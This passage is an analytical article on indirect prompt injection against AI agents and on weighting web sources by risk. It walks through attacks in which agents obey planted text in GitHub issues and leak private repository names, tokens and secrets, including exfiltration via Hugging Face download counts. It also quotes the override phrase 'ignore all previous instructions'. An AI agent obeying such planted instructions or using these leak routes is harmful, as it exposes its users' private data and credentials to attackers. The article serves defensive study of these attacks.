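# How Much Should an AI Agent Trust a Web Page? Source-Based Risk Weighting and User-Generated Content

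## How a web-reading agent can be misled by the text it reads

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that reads material and uses tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by opening web pages, running commands, editing files or posting comments. Much of what it reads on the web comes from people whom neither the user nor the agent's developer knows. Some of this is user-generated content, which is text posted on a site by people the site's owner does not vouch for, such as reviews, forum answers, comments and bug reports. Anyone who can post there can write a post for agents to read and phrase it as an instruction.

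Indirect prompt injection is the practice of planting instructions in material an agent will read, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. It is called "indirect" because the attacker never types anything into the agent. The term goes back to *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), which demonstrated the attack on applications built around language models. In one demonstration, the researchers put an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article that a test search engine running on GPT-4 would read.

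One response is to rate sources by risk, so that the agent starts with less trust in text from a site where anyone can post than in text from a site with one accountable publisher. How much this can help depends on how text on a page affects the agent's actions.

### From a request to a command

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and gives the address of an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss it. An issue is an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what happens next inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most of it carries over to other agents:

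1. The agent program assembles a prompt, the text it will hand to the model. The prompt holds standing instructions from the developer, a list of the available tools, some facts about the machine (the current folder, for instance) and the user's sentence.
2. The program turns the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary. From these the model produces new tokens, which amount either to a final answer or to a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the issue page.
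3. The program, rather than the model, fetches the page. It then appends the page's text to the prompt.
4. The program queries the model again with the longer prompt. The user's sentence and whatever the author of the issue wrote now sit in the same input.
5. The model picks the next tool call in the light of all of it: open a file, say, or run a command. The program carries that out, appends the result and goes round again, until the model produces a message for the user.

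A model's context is the material it receives with each query, and the context window is the context's maximum size in tokens. The context mostly grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so a page the agent fetched at the start can still influence a command it runs much later. The page can also remain an influence after the user's next message, because the program carries the history forward, replacing it with a condensed version when space runs short.

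OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a page of the Codex documentation, uses this situation to illustrate the danger. The user asks Codex to fix an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report. The issue contains a script that reportedly produces an error, with a request to run it and provide the output. When Codex does so, the script sends the latest commit (a saved set of changes to the code, with a note from its author) to an outside server, where the attacker can get it. OpenAI says this leaks the commit message, but a script of that form would also send the changed lines of code.

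The example is hypothetical but well chosen, because nothing in the issue looks out of place. Bug reports routinely ask readers to run something and report back. The user also told the agent to act on this page, so the agent can't do the task if it ignores everything there. It has to learn from the issue what the bug is and how to reproduce it, without letting the issue's author decide what data leaves the machine.

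### Why the model has no firm boundary

Developers try to tell the model which text carries authority. Bolin lists four roles that Codex assigns to items in the prompt, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. Agents commonly add a role for tool output, which includes web pages. The model is meant to use text in this role as needed but never obey it.

The trouble is that the labels are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model has no separate channel for commands. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting injections, explains that sources with different levels of trust end up in one token sequence, and the same layers of the model process all of it.

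Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and for years attackers could type SQL into a web form and have the database run it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix does not work for language models. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model, by contrast, only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the request and the hidden sentence are both input to the same prediction.

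Training can still teach a model to favour the user's words over a web page's, and the role labels might be a good enough signal for that. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether they are. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different role labels. Only the label varied, so the probes could learn only how a label changes the activations. The researchers then labelled user-style text as tool output. In three of the models, the probes gave the user role a probability between 79% and 88%, when it would have been near zero if the label had determined the result. The style of the text had nearly the same internal effect as a genuine label, and it overrode the label when the two disagreed.

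Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. This is only a correlation, but another of their experiments gives better evidence of a causal link. When they reworded planted text to keep its argument but remove the style it had been imitating, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models they attacked date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. Still, the finding explains why correctly labelling text as coming from a web page can fail to protect an agent.

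Agents often ignore instructions planted in web pages. In the agent test by Ye and colleagues, the plain form of the attack, a fake user command on a web page, worked 0–2% of the time on every model except a small open one, where it worked 26% of the time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed cases of planted instructions on the public web, found by examining 1.2 billion addresses and results from two search services for internet-connected machines. In over 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to around 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

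Those low rates probably make the models look safer than they are. Khodayari and colleagues found their cases by searching for known phrases, and 54 templates account for 95% of what they found, so the sample is mostly crude instructions such as "ignore all previous instructions." A careful attacker writes something more like the bug report above. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks the company sees now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. The company says that most of the attempts on ChatGPT it knows of fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. But one email that outside researchers reported in 2025, disguised as a follow-up to a staff meeting, worked half the time in testing.

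A boundary between instructions and data that holds only most of the time is weaker than the database engine's, which holds whatever the attacker types. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer and blogger who coined the term "prompt injection", criticises commercial filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since 95% is a failing grade in web security. The attacker can easily rephrase and try again. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable".

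### Three ingredients for a leak

If a model can sometimes be fooled, the risk depends on what it can do when that happens. The usual worry is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. Willison argues that this requires a combination of three capabilities, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out.

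The Codex example has all three ingredients, and removing any one of them would prevent the leak. If the repository (the project's store of code) is public, the script sends the attacker a commit that anyone could already read. If only trusted colleagues can write issues, the stranger's script never enters the context. If the agent has no network connection, the script runs but can't send the data. OpenAI keeps internet access off by default while Codex works on a cloud task. That setting also stops the agent from fetching the issue, so it removes two of the ingredients, but it makes the agent much less convenient to use. A user who then pastes the issue in by hand brings the untrusted text back, now labeled as the user's own.

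The third ingredient, a way to send stolen data out, is the hardest to define. Willison points out that any web request can do this, including one that loads an image, and so can a link that the user clicks. Codex lets users restrict the agent to request types meant for retrieving data, which would stop the script in OpenAI's example because it uses an upload. But a request to retrieve a page can still carry stolen data in the URL.

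In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner demonstrated an attack on an agent that used GitHub's official MCP server, a connector that lets a model read and write on GitHub with the user's permissions. Willison (2025) recounts in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that they filed an issue in a public repository asking for the project's author to receive more recognition, including a list of everything else the author was working on. The user asked Claude, Anthropic's model, only to take a look at the issues. The agent went through the user's repositories, including private ones, and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository that exposed the names of the private ones. The untrusted text, the private data and the route for leaking it were all on GitHub, so the attack involved no traffic to a suspicious site.

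Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until someone can reliably detect injections, an agent have at most two of the trifecta's three elements in one session unless a person supervises it. In Meta's example, an assistant that manages an inbox receives a spam message containing instructions to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which requires a judgement about sources, by keeping it away from real private data, or by having a person approve each message before it is sent.

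Meta also corrects the third ingredient by widening it from communicating externally to changing anything at all. A planted instruction can cause harm without any private data leaving, for example by getting the agent to delete files or add a flaw to a program. Data theft requires all three ingredients, but untrusted text and a tool that can do damage are enough for sabotage.

### What a web address identifies

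Rating a source requires a way to identify it, and the most convenient identifier is its web address. The address in OpenAI's example has the form `https://github.com/org/repo/issues/123`, where "org" and "repo" stand for the account and repository names.

| Part | In this address | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | How the browser or agent connects |
| Subdomain | None (in `docs.github.com` it is `docs`) | A named division of the domain, which the domain's owner sets up |
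| Domain | `github.com` | Which host receives the request |
| Path | `/org/repo/issues/123` | Which page the host returns |

MDN's *What is a URL?*, a reference for web developers, compares a URL to a postal address, with the domain as the city and the path as the building. In that comparison, knowing the domain is like knowing which city a letter came from.

In this case the domain belongs to GitHub, which runs the host but wrote almost none of the text on it. The path leads to issue number 123 in a particular project. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access to a repository can open an issue there unless its administrators have turned issues off. Everyone has read access to a public repository, so by default any account holder can put text at such an address. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reports that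 owners can now restrict who may open issues, as they already could for pull requests. An agent cannot tell from the address whether a project's owners have done so.

The shorter path `/org/repo` leads to the project's front page, whose content the project's owners control. That page and the stranger's bug report are both on github.com, so Codex's preset allowlist, a list of domains the agent may connect to, covers both. The issue page may also contain a reply from one of the project's maintainers directly below the stranger's text, and the agent receives the two together in a single fetch.

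## What a source's risk weight measures

Suppose a user trusts the maintainer's reply on that page more than the stranger's bug report above it. The user might be willing to let the maintainer direct the agent's work, think the maintainer is less likely to attempt an attack, or expect the maintainer to be right about the bug. In conversation, "trust" can mean any of these. An agent's designer has to separate authority, danger and truth because they call for different precautions.

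GitHub's documentation is official, very unlikely to contain an attack, and probably accurate about how issues work. But a user who asks an agent to look something up there has not given GitHub authority over which commands the agent runs. If the page recommends a command, the agent has a reason to consider it, and whether to run it still depends on what the user asked for. An anonymous answer on a programming forum has no authority either and is more likely to contain an attack, but it may include the only correct fix on the web. Text can also be both correct and hostile, as when a working fix includes an extra line that uploads the user's passwords.

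Site owners already write instructions for AI systems into their pages. *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's survey of planted instructions on the public web, describes owners who want AI summaries of their pages to include relevant context, which Google counts as benign. An agent can reasonably use that context, though the owner has no authority to demand it. Khodayari and colleagues found a less innocent case on 540 pages of a single host, where the planted text told models to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and to trust no other. This text was meant to change what the model believes. An agent that judges a page's authority to give instructions separately from the truth of its claims can reject the instruction without having to decide whether the page's facts are correct.

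A source weight is the level of risk assigned to a text based on its source, before anyone examines the content. It estimates only how dangerous the text might be, not whether the text is accurate or has the authority to direct the agent.

### How the source changes what an alarm means

Many agent programs run a detector, a classifier that looks for injections in a text before the agent's model reads it. How seriously to take its alarm depends on how common attacks are in texts from that source. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

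chance that a flagged text is hostile = (d × h) / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

Here *d* is the share of injections the detector catches, *f* is the share of clean texts it wrongly flags, and *h* is the share of texts from this source that are hostile. A source weight is an estimate of *h*.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a detector catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean texts. It screens a million texts from each of two sources. In the safer source, 1 text in 100,000 contains an injection, and in the riskier source, 1 in 1,000 does.

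| Per million texts (invented numbers) | Safer source | Riskier source |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hostile texts flagged | 9.5 | 950 |
| Clean texts flagged | about 10,000 | 9,990 |
| Chance that a flagged text is hostile | about 0.1% | about 8.7% |
| Chance that an unflagged text is hostile | about 1 in 2 million | about 1 in 20,000 |

The detector produces nearly the same number of false alarms for both sources, but almost none of the texts it flags from the safer source are hostile. A flagged text from the safer source is about as likely to be hostile as an unscreened text from the riskier source.

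Judging an alarm by the detector's error rate alone is called the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on spotting malicious computer commands, illustrates it with an example from the security researcher Axelsson: if 1 person in 10,000 has a disease and the test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people, nearly everyone who tests positive is healthy. The researchers' own model raised far more false alarms than they expected, and they later traced the excess to the rarity of real attacks.

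Published tests of detectors tend to hide this effect. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then trained their own detectors to look for signs of a successful attack in the record of an agent's tool calls. One had a respectable AUROC, the usual measure, of 0.879 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With 2% of sessions hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for each true one. Its alarm would therefore multiply the odds of an attack by about four, compared with 95 for the invented detector's alarm.

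A real detector performs like the invented one, but only on one benchmark. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors, with each one's threshold set to flag 1% of clean texts. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, where the texts are outputs from an agent's tools. At the AgentDojo rate, an alarm only roughly doubles the odds that a text contains an injection, so nearly all the evidence comes from the source. Liu found that PIGuard's training data had included full BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, caught 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100% on a second agent benchmark.

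Lowering the threshold for flagging text catches more attacks but also flags more clean text. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's clean outputs. Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any output the task needs, and by that measure PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of tasks. In one of them, the flagged text was a tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that an early Meta detector caught 22.8% of injections while wrongly flagging 2.9% of clean texts, but caught only 12.8% once the researchers had cut false alarms to about 1%.

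The two-source example leaves out that *f* also varies with the source. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that detectors confuse injections with legitimate security documentation and policy text because they use similar vocabulary. Google had the same difficulty in its survey, where most raw matches came from research papers, educational posts and articles about prompt injection. If the invented detector wrongly flagged 10% of clean texts on a security forum instead of 1%, the chance that a flagged text from the riskier source is hostile would fall from 8.7% to 0.9%. So a developer who wants to interpret alarms by source needs to estimate both how often each source's texts are hostile and how often the detector wrongly flags its clean ones.

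### BrowseSafe, a detector without source weights

Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, built a detector for agents that operate a web browser. They treat everything from the web as untrusted, whether the attacker owns the site or has only posted a comment on it. The distinctions they do make are between tools:

1. Developers mark every tool that can return outside text, such as a page reader or an email search. Tools that only compute something generally stay unmarked.
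2. When a marked tool returns a result, the program extracts the raw content and discards any summary a model has written, because the attacker's text may have influenced the summary.
3. The program splits long content into chunks and classifies them in parallel while the agent's model plans its next step.
4. If the classifier flags any chunk, the program treats the whole page as malicious.
5. The program then replaces the page with a notice that explains the interruption to the agent. The notice leaves out the details of the attack, in case they mislead the agent after all.

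Zhang and colleagues also propose sending borderline cases to a slower reasoning model.

To train and test the classifier, they generated 14,719 web pages with layouts derived from the outputs of a browser agent in commercial use. They put harmless lookalikes, such as hidden form fields and code comments, in both clean and malicious pages so that the classifier couldn't succeed by treating anything hidden as an attack. Across more than 20 models, average accuracy was 90.2% on pages without lookalikes and 81.2% on pages with three.

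BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the malicious test pages, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged were malicious. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.904, compared with 0.863 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best general-purpose model tested. BrowseSafe took under a second per page, while Sonnet 4.5 took more than 20 seconds. BrowseSafe's F1 score was 0.935 on websites excluded from its training, so it doesn't seem to need familiarity with a site. Its score was lower, at 0.788, on attacks placed in parts of a page where it had seen none during training.

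The 97.8% needs the same correction as the figures in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited. BrowseSafe's scores imply that roughly half the test pages were malicious. If 1 page in 1,000 were, only 5% to 8% of its alarms would be correct. (The upper figure assumes the 1% false-alarm rate the researchers aimed for, and the lower one the 1.7% or so that their scores imply.)

Rejecting a whole page because of one flagged chunk may also unintentionally treat sources unequally. If each clean chunk had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean page of ten chunks would have a nearly 10% chance of being rejected. A clean but long comment thread would then be rejected more often than a short official page because it has more chunks. Zhang and colleagues tested the classifier on whole pages, so their false-alarm figure doesn't account for this effect.

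### When to withhold a text

What should the agent program do with a text that is 8.7% likely to be hostile? It can compare the damage to expect from showing the text with the cost of doing without it, and withhold the text when

(chance of attack) × (chance the agent obeys) × (harm) > cost of losing the text.

The chance of attack is the probability from Bayes' rule, given the detector's verdict. Harm is the damage a successful attack would cause, which depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

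*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports how often agents obeyed planted instructions in a public competition, where 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now out of date. The entrants were also trying hard to succeed, so the figures reflect a determined attacker more than the typical planted instruction.

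The summarising trials by Khodayari and colleagues, which used 100 instructions taken from real pages, are a better guide to typical instructions. Small models followed the instruction 4.2% of the time and closed-source models 0.6%. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection and complied with it anyway. Compliance was lowest, at 0.2%, when the models received the server's raw response. But 25.8% of those trials ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so some of the apparent resistance was a failure to read the page.

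The table below applies the rule to the two invented sources, assuming that the agent obeys 2% of attacks and that losing a text costs the user $1 in time. Each dollar amount is the expected damage from showing one text, and bold type marks the cases where the program should withhold it.

| Text (invented numbers) | Summariser without tools (harm $5) | Agent that can post publicly (harm $1,000) | Agent that can make payments (harm $100,000) |
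|---|---|---|---|
| Safer source, flagged | under $0.01 | $0.02 | **$1.90** |
| Riskier source, flagged | $0.01 | **$1.74** | **$174** |
| Safer source, not flagged | under $0.01 | under $0.01 | under $0.01 |
| Riskier source, not flagged | under $0.01 | under $0.01 | $0.10 |

The source changes the decision only for the agent that can post publicly. The summariser can read everything, since the worst outcome is a bad summary, and the agent with payment access should receive no flagged text, whatever its source. The harm an agent can do varies by a factor of 20,000 with its permissions, while the rate of hostile text varies by a factor of 100 between sources. Permissions are also easier to change, because a developer can remove the payment tool or require the user's approval for each payment but can't make strangers on a forum more honest.

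The 2% should probably be higher in the rows for unflagged texts when the three quantities are multiplied. An attack that gets past a detector is probably better written than one that doesn't, so the agent may be more likely to obey it. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the models' average accuracy was 84.9% on attacks with obvious trigger phrases and 74.6% on camouflaged ones.

The rule also applies to one text at a time, whereas an agent may read hundreds in a session. An agent that reads 200 texts from the riskier source has an 18% chance of meeting at least one hostile text, if attacks are independent of each other. Over the same 200 texts, the detector has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm. If every alarm stops the task, false alarms will stop most tasks of this length.

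### How often real pages carry planted instructions

The example assumed 1 hostile text in 100,000 for the safer source and 1 in 1,000 for the riskier. The best available measurement of the rate on the real web comes from Khodayari and colleagues. They took 1.2 billion addresses from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 1 page in 124,000.

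This is a lower bound, because a search for known English phrases misses attacks in other languages and those with unusual wording. But it also includes many instructions that few people would call attacks on the user. Thousands are meant to protect a site's data or to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. Among all 15,387 instructions in the study, including those from the two search services for internet-connected machines, only 13 were attempts to extract data and 157 were attempts to make a system execute destructive commands. If only those 170 count as hostile, the rate is below 1 page in 7 million. A risk weight therefore depends heavily on what its author counts as an attack.

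Many of these instructions would never reach an agent's model. About 70% are in places a browser doesn't display, such as code comments, metadata and the headers a server sends before the page. Whether the model receives them depends on how the agent program converts the page.

Google's survey also used Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Google describes the attempts at data theft and destruction as few and unsophisticated, mostly pranks or experiments by individual site owners. Malicious instructions nevertheless rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't report how many it found or what share of pages had them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a parallel search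 by the security company Forcepoint for live attacks containing similar phrases. This kind of search can show that attacks exist but can't measure how rare they are.

Neither Google nor Khodayari and colleagues compared sites with user-generated content against other sites. Google's survey covers blogs, forums and comments, but it doesn't separate them from the rest, and it omits most social media because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Khodayari and colleagues did record who had planted each instruction in the crawl:

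| Who planted it | Instructions | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outside contributors of listings, such as job adverts | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

The study does not establish that comments are the safest part of the web, because it has no count of how many crawled pages had comments, and nobody else has published one. If 1% of the pages had comments, then about 1 in 94,000 of those pages contained an instruction planted by a user, which is higher than the rate for site operators, about 1 page in 160,000. If 10% had comments, the users' rate drops to about 1 in 940,000, far below the operators'.

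The closest thing to a measured source weight is Khodayari and colleagues' breakdown by topic and popularity. They found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular domains and much higher rates beyond the first 100,000. Job listing, shopping and web hosting sites had elevated rates, even among some of the popular sites, while banking and air travel sites had lower ones. Job and shopping sites often publish text from outsiders, which fits the usual view that such text is riskier. But the researchers sorted sites by subject rather than by who can post, so this evidence is only suggestive.

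Even a perfect survey of the web wouldn't show how often a particular agent encounters attacks, because agents don't read pages at random. A project maintainer's agent may read every issue in one repository, and an attacker who wants to reach that maintainer will post there, however rare attacks are elsewhere. For now, the argument for rating such places as riskier has to rely mainly on how attacks work and only slightly on attack counts.

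### Whether to grade sources at all

One could object that grading sources helps attackers. If an agent examines forum posts closely and lets official documentation through, attackers will put their text in the documentation. Willison's objection to filters that miss a few attacks also applies here, since attackers can look for sources with a low risk weight. On this view, an agent should distrust all web text equally, which is how BrowseSafe is built.

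Grading sources by risk can reduce the interruptions that false alarms cause. Suppose an agent reads a million texts, 900,000 from the safer source in the earlier example and 100,000 from the riskier one. If the detector screens everything, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and misses 5 or 6 of the 109 hostile texts. If it screens only the riskier source, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and 14 hostile texts get through. Avoiding 9,000 interruptions may be worth letting through eight or nine more hostile texts, at least for an agent with few permissions.

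But if half of the attackers on the riskier source move to the safer one, about 62 hostile texts get through instead of 14. Screening everything would still miss only 5 or 6, so its benefit depends largely on whether attackers move.

Most people who plant instructions today show little sign of adapting to defences. The majority are site operators writing on their own pages, who have no other site to move to. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the affected pages and found planted instructions in 65.8% of those from a year earlier. But we can learn little from these static texts about someone who is after a particular company's data. The competition entrants found attack strategies that worked across 21 of its 41 scenarios and on several families of models, which suggests that motivated people search for whatever works. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach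 to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes injection as an evolving threat that nobody can solve permanently. Research on detectors has mostly ignored attackers who adapt to the defence. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited tested them.

Moving costs money, however, and Google notes that attackers generally weigh costs against benefits. Suppose a successful attack earns the attacker $1,000 and 2% of attacks succeed, so each agent that reads the text earns the attacker $20 on average. A forum account is free, so posting there pays off with a single reader. If breaking into a software company's documentation costs $5,000, the attacker breaks even only if 250 agents read the page before the company notices. A popular page could have that many readers in a day, but most pages don't.

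The objection is therefore strongest against weights based on past counts of attacks. A forum with no recorded attacks is an easy place for attackers to start, and its clean record ends once they learn that agents trust it. A weight based on how hard it is for a stranger to put text on the page is more reliable, because the difficulty remains after attackers learn of the rating. The weight still shouldn't be so low that the agent skips the check, since breaking in is sometimes worth the effort.

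The saving in attention is also less certain than it looks, because it came from an invented hundredfold difference between the sources. No study has measured such a difference between sites where anyone can post and sites where only the owner can. With a twofold difference, screening only the riskier source would miss most of the attacks. The benefit also shrinks as detectors improve. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's clean outputs in Liu's test, and a detector that did as well on real web pages could screen everything and lose almost no clean text.

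Uniform distrust is easiest to defend when the issue is authority. There is no need for any web page to have authority over a user's agent, so denying it to all of them does no harm, and a low risk weight should never restore it. Decisions about which texts to withhold or show to a person are different because every false alarm has a downside for the user. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest a graded response at that stage, with stricter checks on the agent's later tool calls when a page looks borderline but the detector lets it through.

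## Why issue trackers and question-and-answer sites are rated riskier

Almost anyone can open an issue on a public GitHub project or post an answer on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. This openness is the usual reason for rating issue trackers and question-and-answer sites as risky. But product reviews are about as open, and they seem a much smaller danger to a coding agent. Five properties appear to matter:

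- A stranger can write there without anyone's approval.
- An attacker can pick a page that a particular target is likely to read.
- Commands and requests for action are normal there, so a hostile instruction looks ordinary.
- Software may start the agent reading without anyone asking for it.
- The reader is often a coding agent with credentials, such as the tokens that let a program act on someone's account.

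Several factors increase, in different ways, the expected damage from showing an agent text from issue trackers and question-and-answer sites. Anyone can post, and attackers can choose which page to post on, so a given agent is more likely to encounter an attack. Commands are normal on these sites, so the agent is probably more likely to obey a hostile one, and a detector has more trouble picking it out. If the agent reads pages automatically, no person is there who might notice something odd, and if it has credentials, a successful attack can do more harm.

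Automatic reading and credentials are properties of the agent, though, not the site, so the same bug report can be dangerous to one agent and harmless to another. A source weight alone can't capture that difference.

The table below compares five kinds of source, including the README, a file that introduces a software project and usually explains how to install it. The entries are judgements about typical public sites, not measurements.

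| Source | Who can write | Can the attacker pick the reader? | Are commands normal? | Does reading start automatically? | Does the agent hold credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | Any account holder, by default | Yes, by posting in the target's own project | Yes, as steps to reproduce a bug | Often | Usually, for the project's code |
| Question-and-answer site | Any account holder | Only by topic | Yes, as proposed fixes | Seldom | Often, since coding agents look up errors |
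| Product review | Any account holder or buyer | Only by product | No | Sometimes, when a shop summarises reviews | Sometimes, for payments |
| Vendor's documentation | The vendor's staff, and outsiders whose edits the vendor accepts | Only by product | Yes | Seldom | Often |
| Stranger's README | The repository's owner, who could be anyone | Only by getting the target to use the project | Yes, as installation steps | Seldom | Often |

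Documentation has as many commands as an issue tracker, and the same coding agents read both. If an issue tracker deserves the higher risk rating, the reason must be that strangers can write there, that they can target a particular reader, or that agents read it without being asked to.

### Attacks through GitHub issues

Researchers have demonstrated several attacks through GitHub issues, and the attacks differ in how much the user has to do before the agent reads the attacker's text.

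In the May 2025 demonstration against GitHub's MCP server, the agent read the attacker's issue only after the user asked it to look at the project's issues. The attacker could predict what the target would read, because maintainers read the issues in their own projects.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, of the security company Invariant Labs, ran the attack on demonstration repositories. In its pull request, the agent disclosed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop, the program they used, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but they point out that many users choose to allow every call and then stop watching.

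GitHub had no bug to fix, because the server fetched what the agent requested, using permissions the user had granted. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner recommend limiting the agent to one repository per session, which would have prevented this leak however persuasive the issue was. Invariant offers software that enforces such a limit.

RoguePilot, an attack that Orca Security published in February 2026, worked without the user asking the agent to read anything. GitHub Codespaces, a service for programming on a remote machine, lets developers open a codespace directly from an issue. When a developer did this, GitHub passed the issue's description to Copilot, its coding assistant, as a prompt, so a stranger's text arrived where the developer's own request would normally be.

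Orca first tried a harmless version, a request for a dark mode that ended by telling Copilot to talk like a pirate, and Copilot did so. An attacker could also put the instruction in a kind of comment that GitHub doesn't display, so the developer would see only the feature request.

Orca then used a pull request prepared in advance to get Copilot to read a file outside its permitted folder. The file contained a token that usually grants read and write access to the repository. Copilot sent the token to an outside server, and whoever holds it can take over the repository. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has patched the flaw. Orca doesn't explain which step the patch blocks, but it first advises treating issue text as untrusted and not feeding it to agents automatically.

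Some projects run an agent on new issues with nobody present. They often use GitHub Actions, a service that runs a scripted series of steps, called a workflow, whenever a chosen event occurs. The security company Aikido found workflows in real projects that insert an issue's text directly into an agent's prompt.

Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked three agents of this kind in their makers' own repositories and presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the agents were running in their default configurations. Each attack began with the text of a public issue. The details in the table come from Arent's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*.

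| Agent | What triggered the reading | What the attack could reach | What the maker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A mention of Claude in the issue | All the workflow's secrets, including a GitHub token and an Anthropic key | Removed most commands, then closed two further routes, over about three months |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | The opening of any new issue | The workflow's secrets, and with them write access to the project's code | Redesigned how the tool decides what to trust |
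| Codex (OpenAI) | A workflow that checks issues for duplicates | A GitHub token | Split the workflow into jobs with separate copies of the project, and made the agent's workspace read-only |

The Codex workflow was vulnerable despite its precautions because its two agents worked in the same folder. The first agent classified the issue and was supposed to have no tools, since it would be reading a stranger's text. A fixed check then examined its answer, and the second agent applied the label using the GitHub token. But the first agent could leave a file in the folder that the second would load as its own instructions. The classification itself was fine, so it passed the check, and the attacker's text reached the second agent with no sign that it came from a stranger.

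Anthropic's repairs show how hard it is to block every way of leaking data. After the first two, the agent could no longer run general commands or publish what it had read in the workflow's log, but it could still contact about 98 preset hosts without asking. One was Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models where anyone can sign up. Each request for a model there raises a public download count, and Meged used those counts to spell out a secret.

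It is less clear how many other projects are exposed. Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The pattern also extends beyond these three products. Vaughan (2026), in *GitLost and the Agentic Workflow Injection Threat*, describes a July 2026 attack in which one public issue was enough to leak private data from GitHub's own agent workflows.

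Automatic reading also lets the attacker keep trying. Suppose an agent reads every new issue and obeys 2% of planted instructions. An attacker who posts 35 differently worded issues then has about an even chance that at least one works, provided the attempts are independent and nobody blocks the account. In the GitHub MCP case, the attacker would have had to wait each time for the user to ask about issues.

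All of these demonstrations come from companies that sell security products or services, and they show what an attacker could do without measuring how often attacks happen. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed its findings. Still, Meged's targets were working agents that leading AI companies had set up for themselves, so it is hard to dismiss the combination of open posting, automatic reading and credentials as artificial.

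Anthropic and OpenAI responded by changing what their agents could do after reading an issue. The changes Arent describes don't affect who can write one, which makes sense for public projects that need bug reports from strangers.

### Forums and question-and-answer sites

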